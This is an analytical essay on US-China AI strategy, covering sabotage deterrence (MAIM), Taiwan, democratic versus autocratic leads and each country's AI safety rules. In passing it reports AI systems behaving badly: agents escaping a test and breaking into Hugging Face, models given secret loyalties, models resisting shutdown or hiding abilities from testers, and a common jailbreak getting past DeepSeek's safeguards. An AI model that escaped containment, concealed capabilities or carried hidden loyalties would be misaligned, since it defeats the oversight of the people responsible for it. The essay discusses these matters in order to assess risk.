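Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of sabotage could keep any state from racing to superintelligence alone. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first.

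The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from the premise that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others. Rivals could not trust that state to hold back, or to keep control of what it had built. But they could spy on its AI projects and damage them, because such projects depend on huge data centres and a fragile supply chain. The leader would then have to choose between slowing down and risking a war, and MAIM rests on the assumption that it would slow down.

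Under the proposed sabotage strategy, a worried state would begin with espionage and covert interference in a rival's AI development, then move to open cyberattacks, eventually to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps are meant to warn the rival and give it time to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on thresholds and inspections. The first claim is unconvincing, because American and Chinese companies keep building larger data centres and the American government has encouraged its companies to go faster. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked why states had not yet gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage. A defender of MAIM could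 answer that nobody had yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack, but MAIM would then be a forecast rather than a description of the present.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, who were among the first to criticise MAIM, objected that neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats the objection in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Abecassis adds that developers whose training run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he knows of, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never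 stopped it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that today's projects are easy to damage. The largest data centres are hard to build underground because they give off so much heat, most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but only by spending time and money that it needs for research.

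Chip factories would matter more than data centres as targets. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 percent of the stock but leaves the supply of new chips intact. The country would regain its old stock in about 11 months, and after two years it would be only four or five months behind where it would otherwise have been. These estimates are optimistic for the defender, which would also have to rebuild power connections and buildings, perhaps under further attack. Even so, an attacker that wanted a delay of many years would have to stop chip production as well.

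Threatening only to delay a project may not deter a state from pursuing it. The RAND critics argue that a state that stops its programme loses about as much as it would in an attack. Suppose a state would gain 100 from superintelligence and lose 10 from a failed attempt. It should then try if its chance of success is above about one in eleven, so sabotage would have to work about 91 percent of the time to deter it. The attacker could make failure worse by threatening power grids or ports, but Abecassis warns that this kind of punishment is much more likely to escalate than sabotage of the project itself.

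Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, and it might choose safer methods if rivals threatened sabotage only over the most dangerous ones. If it ignored all warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These are real benefits, but slowing a race and learning about an opponent is less than the name "mutual assured malfunction" implies.

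### Whether anyone would believe the threat

The attacker also has to survive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather live with the risk of American domination than invite nuclear war by attacking an American laboratory. Wildeford and Delaney also note that governments regard training AI as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable, but MAIM would require them to see large training runs almost as acts of war.

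Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than on retaliating afterwards. A saboteur therefore need not survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if nobody knows who would carry it out. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison leaves out the main difficulty, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

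They expect attitudes to change as governments grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND critics' description of the threats as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage is self-defence. This argument would settle little in a crisis, because an American president could equally call the laboratory a defence against China and the sabotage an attack.

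Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest reply is that the danger would exist without MAIM, because a rival will think about sabotage if superintelligence threatens its survival. Bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would then lead to mistaken attacks, and agreed warnings and inspections might prevent some of them. They add that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might go straight to war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's work.

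### A threshold nobody can see

A nuclear launch is a distinct event that early-warning systems can detect, whereas AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a leader could approach superintelligence in steps too small for any one to justify a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the line at which a rival would intervene. They think this research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Others find it plausible that the last stage would be much faster, in which case a rival would have to notice the start and respond almost at once. The line is also hard to draw because developers already use AI for part of their research, and the share grows with each model. A system built to write ordinary software will usually be good at writing AI software too.

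A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside, and even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies. The state could threaten other targets until it got inspections, but the other side would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

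Hendrycks and Khoja say that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But the example also counts against their argument, because if a vague American threat keeps China away from the power grid, it may keep China away from American data centres as well.

### How likely China would be to act

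Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance, roughly, that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he puts the chance that it would act at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 percent. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. On the first estimate, he notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might be taken by surprise.

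The same numbers imply a 42 percent chance that China would act and a 17 percent chance that it would act and the United States would press on. That last outcome is the most dangerous, although "acting" could mean cyberattacks rather than missiles. Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that these pressures slow AI development by at least six months. But he counts China as having acted only if its attacks cause a delay of that length, so by his own definition the chance of the delay should be at least 42 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgement, and they depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

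### Taiwan

An AI race could most easily turn into a war over Taiwan, because of the island's chip factories. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. China already claims Taiwan, so it would not need to invent a dispute to act.

A blockade of Taiwan would let China restrict American AI without firing at American territory, and it would cut off the supply of new chips that makes a strike on data centres so ineffective. American export controls may also have reduced what China would lose from a blockade, because the fewer advanced chips it gets from Taiwanese factories, the less it loses if that supply stops. China would still lose trade, and probably the chips its companies obtain abroad.

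Because chips already installed in American data centres would keep running, a blockade would have the most effect if it began years before superintelligence, when there was the least evidence that superintelligence was coming. It could backfire if the American government responded by giving one leading project most of the remaining chips. New chip factories in the United States will gradually make a blockade less useful, which protects the supply but could give an already fearful rival government a reason to act sooner.

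War could also start over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI and then spread to AI infrastructure. In 1964, Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked attack on China but were willing to consider attacking during a wider war. Delaney expects similar reasoning about AI, since attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting.

### Signs that the danger is growing

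The risk of a preventive attack depends at least as much on what governments believe about AI as on how capable it is. That risk rises if leaders in Washington or Beijing start to treat AGI as a single prize that will settle the balance of power, and if their armed forces begin planning strikes on AI infrastructure. A sudden drop in what companies publish, combined with signs that AI is doing most of their research, would also alarm a rival. So would large stockpiles of chips or a rush to finish chip factories outside Taiwan.

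Underground or widely scattered data centres are harder to interpret. The RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres because they make an attack less likely to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that it can avoid disaster however AI develops. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a rival would see such protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. Both views could be right at different times, since finished defences discourage an attack, but a rival that sees them being built may decide it has to strike before they are complete.

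Unclear thresholds weaken deterrence because the leader does not know which step would provoke an attack, and may keep going, believing the next one is safe. They also make restraint harder, because a government willing to stop short of the danger would not know where to stop and could not easily prove that it had. Its rival might then attack a harmless project, or break its own promises for fear of being the only one to keep them. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would.

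Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can count buildings and chips more easily than they can judge a model's capabilities. But governments would have to give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind, and agree to do so before anyone could show them that the danger was real.

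## Whether it matters which state leads

How much other countries should fear the state that leads in AI depends partly on what it would do with its power. Many American politicians think the world can trust the United States with that power. At a Hudson Institute event in June 2026, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" of the AI contest and China the "supervillain" (Quaggin 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). A more careful version of this view is that a democracy would use a decisive lead with more restraint than an autocracy.

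People who argue about whether it matters which state leads in AI often merge three questions. The first is what the state's present leaders want to do with a lead. The second is whether its institutions would let anyone stop those leaders, or their successors, from doing something worse. The third is whether the state's values would change once its power is secure. They may, because it would then no longer need allies abroad or, perhaps, consent at home.

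### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic's chief executive has made the fullest case for a democratic lead, and his company has added to it. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), set out a strategy for democracies. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), described the dangers that he thinks make it necessary. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) then compared a future in which the United States keeps a large lead with one in which China draws almost level. Together they rest on five premises:

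1. AI may soon let one country overpower the others, and nuclear weapons might not protect them.
2. AI can make repression permanent, because a ruler will no longer depend on people to carry it out.
3. If democracies do not secure a lead, the Chinese Communist Party will take it or come close.
4. Democratic institutions would keep a leading democracy from abusing its AI.
5. Democracies can gain a lead without causing a worse disaster on the way.

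Amodei argues that the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear deterrence, though he does not claim that AI will defeat it. He adds that a state might take over others through surveillance and propaganda alone, without giving them a clear moment to retaliate. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark objects that the strategy fails whatever one's politics, because no state knows how to control AGI.

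The premise about repression is the most persuasive. Today's autocrats depend on people who may refuse orders. Amodei expects that powerful AI could read most of the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with a government. Even if several countries had equally good AI and none could conquer another, each could still oppress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

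An American lead would therefore free people in China only if the United States used it to change China. Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies, which he calls an "entente", that would combine military superiority and shared benefits with a block on its adversaries' access to chips. Its opponents would eventually find it better to "give up competing with democracies". In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a favourable account, Corr (2025) suggests that Beijing would get the benefits only if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, so that citizens could build a movement for democracy.

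This is compellence combined with a reward. A supporter can reasonably say that its aims are good and that few people would die, but China's leaders would see it as a plan to end their rule. "Restraint" in this argument still means using a lead, but for better purposes and with less violence.

In the better of Anthropic's two futures, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and Washington has "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster, and its cheap data centres give it influence across poorer countries. No democratic government misuses its lead in either future. Yet in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had ranked democracies with advanced AI second on his list of threats, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of other autocracies and AI companies.

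Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation would protect its models from copying, and government promotion of American AI abroad would bring customers to American companies. According to The Decoder, critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. This doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check the premises independently.

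### What democracies have done with superior force

Established democracies have almost never fought wars against each other, which many political scientists regard as one of the firmest findings in their field. But many studies find that democracies fight non-democracies about as often as autocracies do. The finding therefore offers little reassurance to China or the many other countries that are not democracies.

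Democracies choose their wars carefully. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies won about nine in ten of the wars they started between 1816 and 1987. They attribute this partly to elected leaders' fear that voters will punish them for a defeat. That fear would restrain a democracy least when it had a decisive lead, since nearly every war would then look easy to win. An army of machines would weaken this caution further by sparing voters the casualties.

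Democracies have not reliably spared civilians either. In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Alexander Downes found that democracies were at least as likely as autocracies to attack civilians when a war dragged on and losses mounted.

The record of covert action gives weaker support to the argument that a democracy's lead would be safer. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 secret American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. Some targeted elected leaders, as in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Voters could not object to operations they didn't know about. If AI makes hacking, bribery and deception more effective, it will strengthen covert intervention, which elections restrain least.

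Recent American conduct has strengthened these doubts. A critic in Current Affairs objected that Amodei divided the world into good democracies and bad autocracies even though the United States had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. The war on Iran followed in February 2026.

Autocracies also differ in how often they start conflicts. Jessica Weeks found in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that civilian dictators who answer to a party elite started conflicts about as rarely as democratic leaders did. Military rulers and dictators with unchecked personal power started more. China's collective leadership after Mao belonged to the more cautious group, but Xi Jinping has since removed the presidential term limit and purged many senior generals, so China may no longer belong to it.

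China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. That record is better than America's, but China has had much less power to use far from home. A country's behaviour while others can resist it is also weak evidence of how it would behave if they couldn't.

The strongest historical support for the democratic case comes from how the victors of 1945 treated the countries they occupied. West Germany and Japan became sovereign democracies within about ten years. The Soviet Union imposed one-party rule on eastern Europe and maintained it until 1989, partly with tanks. The comparison is imperfect because the United States needed Germany and Japan as allies against the Soviet Union, whereas a state with a decisive lead in AI would have no such rival. Still, the difference was large, and it fits the view that institutions and values affect what a victor does with power, even if they don't prevent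 wars.

### Whether democratic institutions would survive

A court cannot arrest anyone by itself. Its rulings restrain a president because officials, police and soldiers carry them out, or at least refuse to help him break them.

On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and lawmakers got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office. South Korea has conscription, but the troops at the assembly included professional special forces, so a professional army can show the same reluctance. Refusal fails if too few people join in. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the leadership sent other units.

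Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They describe three ways a coup could happen. A head of state could have military and government AI built to obey him personally. Insiders at a developer could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to the models they help to build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and strategy.

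All three dangers exist in a democracy, and a lead over other countries doesn't reduce them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people already in power could take over an automated army in a "self-coup", and that a foreign enemy or the company that built the army could also take it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that automation would remove a restraint on governments, which today cannot harm their populations too badly without also harming the families of their own soldiers and police. Better surveillance could also let governments break up protests before they grew.

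A democracy might also decline without a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research finding that elected executives who gradually expand their powers now do more damage to democracies than soldiers who seize power. The paper describes officials who still sign every decision while AI systems and their suppliers determine which options are feasible. Voters would then have less to decide, even though elections would continue.

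People could build AI to prevent these outcomes. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most dangerous capabilities. An AI soldier that reliably refused illegal orders might be harder to intimidate than a human one. Dividing control among suppliers and agencies would also help, although *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that this works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Amodei is most afraid of too few "fingers on the button", which would let a few people operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might need to oversee such weapons directly.

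These safeguards take time and openness, which a race discourages. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would undermine liberal democracy in the country that ran it. A secret national project of the kind Congress's China commission recommended would give a small group control of the best AI just when that AI was most useful for seizing power. The premise that democratic institutions would restrain a leader is reasonable for today's United States because its government still needs millions of people to cooperate. The premise would hold for an automated state only if that state had already built equivalent checks into its machines.

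### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the American government and Anthropic fought over who sets limits on the military's use of AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the Pentagon then insisted on "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no* reports that Amodei, the CEO, estimated that the company already supported 98 to 99 percent of potential uses.

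Anthropic did not oppose military AI, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it had been the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but he objected to autonomous weapons because current AI is too unreliable to use lethal force without human control. Officials threatened to compel the company under a Cold War-era law, according to DW.

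The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. It issued designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear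 the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

The dispute partly supports the democratic case. A company publicly refused the armed forces, stayed in business and persuaded at least two federal judges, which is hard to imagine in China. But the government punished the company for insisting on limits, and more than half a year of litigation had not settled whether it could legally do so. A contract cannot protect the public for long if the government can turn to a less demanding supplier.

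A promise to use AI lawfully protects people only as far as the law does. Amodei thinks, for example, that the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation in public places. Until recently, nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but a government could use AI to work out the loyalties of most citizens from them. He would like Congress to legislate against this. Legislation would also address the fair objection that one company's terms of service should not set the limits on an elected government.

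Anthropic's limit on surveillance covers only domestic surveillance, so it would not stop the United States from using AI to monitor foreigners. American voters and courts have never protected foreigners as they protect Americans. A democracy that never used AI against its own people could still use it to coerce others.

### What China says it wants

China's official documents treat AI mainly as a way to strengthen the economy and the state. The 2017 national AI plan called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, but also said AI had an irreplaceable role in maintaining social stability. The AI Plus programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The country's main planning agency has compared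 AI to the steam engine and electricity.

In its 2019 defence white paper, Beijing promised that China would never seek hegemony or spheres of influence, but refused to rule out force against Taiwan. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, as well as exclusive groups that hinder other countries' AI development. Such statements are easy to make, but they show which American policies Beijing finds most threatening, since the entente would be an exclusive group that used AI to change China's political system.

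Chinese commentators often describe American controls as the latest attempt to keep China weak. *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative*, in the state-run newspaper Global Times, compares them to CoCom, the Western committee that restricted technology exports to communist countries during the Cold War. It calls talk of a Chinese AI threat a "hysterical reaction" to China's progress. The newspaper speaks for a government that wants the controls lifted, but some specialists are also worried about American capabilities. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, after the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

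American talk of dominance can also weaken the people in China who favour caution. Transformer reports that one Chinese participant at a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai complained that Trump's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China.

### Whether the danger of a Chinese lead is proven

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He was responding to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei warned that if China led in AI, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard accepts that the United States needs strong AI and defences. But he asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and like Fearon, he doubts that a better model alone produces a better army. He also accuses Amodei of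 inconsistency for warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey the Chinese government.

Bauschard's questions apply equally to an American lead. If a better model isn't enough for China to dominate the United States, it isn't enough for the United States to contain China, and the entente loses much of its purpose. A defender of Amodei could reply that a government shouldn't wait for proof of a danger that might be irreversible. That is a good reason to guard against a Chinese lead, but China can apply the same reasoning to an American one.

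Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study AI governance, argued in The Wire China that China was not racing to AGI at all. They cited the scepticism among influential Chinese people, which Delaney also noted, and the lack of any Manhattan Project-style investment. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. American companies have stretched the evidence before. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to Transformer.

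The evidence suggests that China is currently racing to AGI much less than people in Washington often claim. That does not settle what its government would do with AGI, because leaders who doubt AGI today could change their minds quickly if an American or Chinese laboratory built it.

People who fear a Chinese lead point to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute calls this "just the first bitter sip" of what Beijing plans for everyone else.

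Xinjiang shows that China's government is willing to use AI for mass repression and that no court, newspaper or election stopped it. It is also good evidence of what would happen to people who came under Beijing's direct rule, which matters greatly to Taiwan. It is much weaker evidence that China wants to rule distant countries, because many governments that were brutal at home have been cautious abroad. Anthropic makes the more limited claim that China's exports of surveillance technology have helped other autocrats suppress dissent. A Chinese lead in AI could spread repression through such exports without conquest.

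### How other countries see the two leaders

Most governments outside the American and Chinese camps have avoided choosing between them. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and, three months later, a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI. More than 120 states co-sponsored the American resolution and more than 140 the Chinese one, so many must have co-sponsored both.

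Opinion in Southeast Asia is almost evenly divided. Each year, the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics and business people in the region whether it should side with China or the United States if it had to choose. A narrow majority chose China in 2024 (50.5 percent) and the United States in 2025 (52.3 percent). The question is about foreign policy in general rather than AI, but the answers suggest that many people who would have to live with whichever state led would not choose between the two on their political systems alone.

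These countries also have practical reasons to want neither superpower far ahead. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, says they get access to nearly the best AI mainly through open models that catch up with the leaders within months. In the future Anthropic considers better, Chinese companies would lose most of the world market, and these countries would lose the choice of supplier that now protects them.

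Even America's allies have reasons to doubt an American lead. In 2013, Germans learned that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. In January 2025, Trump declined to rule out using military force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a democracy and NATO member. Many allies would still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but they have less reason than American voters to trust in American elections, because their citizens can't vote in them.

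### What power might do to the leader's values

States have often broken promises to weaker parties once they no longer needed those parties. In 1984, China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its freedoms for 50 years after the 1997 handover. At the handover, Hong Kong's economy was about 18 percent the size of mainland China's. By 2020, when Beijing imposed a national security law that ended most organised opposition in Hong Kong, it was about 2 percent. Other things had changed too, including China's leader and the scale of protest in Hong Kong, but China also had much less to lose economically from repressing the city.

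The United States treated Native American nations similarly. It ratified more than 300 treaties with them between 1778 and 1871, and broke many of these as its settlers and army grew stronger. It was a democracy, but most Native people could not vote in its elections. If AI made workers and soldiers unnecessary, a government would no longer need anything from its own citizens, and might come to treat them as it had treated outsiders.

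A state with a secure lead would also have to stay trustworthy for a very long time. Elections let voters remove a bad government, but they also give voters a chance to choose one that will not leave. If every newly elected government had a 5 percent chance of wanting to use decisive AI to take permanent control, the chance that at least one of ten would try is about 40 percent. If courts, officers and safeguards built into the AI could stop three in four attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed falls to about 12 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why such safeguards could matter more than the good intentions of whoever is in office when the state wins its lead. An autocracy changes leaders less often, but it has almost no way to stop a bad one.

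## How the United States and China differ on AI safety and control

Neither the American nor the Chinese political system would protect people from an AI that had stopped obeying its makers. China's leaders now discuss that danger in speeches and official guidance, while President Trump has compared warnings of catastrophe to hoaxes. The contrast is less clear in practice, because China's binding rules deal mostly with what AI may tell the public, and a few American companies publish more about dangerous capabilities than most Chinese companies do. Officials, companies, researchers and citizens also disagree within each country, so a claim about "the Chinese view" or "the American view" usually describes only one of these groups.

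### Two meanings of "safety"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and officials use it for problems as different as stopping a chatbot from criticising the Communist Party and stopping it from disabling its off switch. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists models that produce illegal content, foreign export controls that cut off chips, and models that resist being shut down as risks inherent in AI.

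Censoring AI models and keeping them under human control involve some of the same methods, because both require a model that follows rules. But censorship is meant to help the state control what people read, and a model could refuse every forbidden political question and still hide its abilities from testers. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework's 2025 version protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily (2025). Beijing may sincerely want all three, but a rule that promotes social stability may not help humanity survive.

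Americans use the word "safety" just as loosely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard, Transformer reports. In June 2025, the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). American companies use the word for everything from protecting children to preventing human extinction.

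### Harmful content and political stability

China's strictest AI rules concern what chatbots tell the public. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country. They also forbid terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information. Before offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must assess its security and register it with the authorities. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, where dangerous capabilities would normally appear first.

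TC260's 2024 requirements turned these rules into a test. Developers had to write at least 2,000 test questions and check the answers to a random 1,000, of which 90 percent had to be acceptable. A model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5 percent of those on another list. The second list included ordinary questions about Chinese politics and history, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot refuse everything on those subjects. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), followed and took effect that November.

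Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, with concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs playing a smaller part. Some of China's newer work is more technical. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began building a state-run benchmark in 2026 to test models for problems such as data leaks and false answers.

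The US Constitution prevents the government from banning most political speech, so lawmakers target particular harms. A 2025 federal law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. California has passed rules for companion chatbots, partly to protect children and people at risk of suicide.

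The Trump administration also has political preferences about AI output. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In the AI Action Plan, published the same month, the White House told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. These measures affect what the government buys and recommends, and Americans can still use any chatbot they like. China's rules apply to every chatbot that companies offer to the public there.

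### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Both governments fear that AI will help people build weapons or attack computer networks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It calls this "loss of control" over knowledge, although the AI in its example obeys its user. One remedy it proposes is to keep sensitive material out of the training data. Sheehan and Singer consider the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, but find its answer, a call for stronger assessment, unsatisfying.

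Criminals used AI in 2026 to carry out automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities around the world, according to *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that two American systems, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure, as The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

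The American Action Plan assigns CAISI to test leading models for cyber and weapons risks. It also says that institutions receiving federal research money should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. But it does not require AI developers to pass a safety test before releasing a model. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would make developers of the largest models join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

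Some US states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, including through a model escaping its developer's control. New York passed a similar law that gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome.

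The biggest practical difference in controlling misuse comes from how companies release their models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers, as the leading American developers do, can block a request or ban a user. But anyone who downloads one of China's open-weight models can remove its safeguards. Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of these models shows the limits of safeguards that only the developer controls. TC260 makes the same criticism of open models in Framework 3.0 and adds that a developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot check how their safety rules work.

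When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants the world to buy American AI, and the tests are more than a year old. However, other researchers can repeat them because DeepSeek's models are free to download. American safeguards can fail too. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

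Open models also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Investigators there used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because more restricted American models were less useful for the work.

Chinese companies have recently become more cautious about what they release. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages after security reviews, and Alibaba has kept its strongest model closed. MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version of its M4 model and offered them to a few Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. If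 this continues, Chinese and American companies will handle misuse in increasingly similar ways.

### Military use

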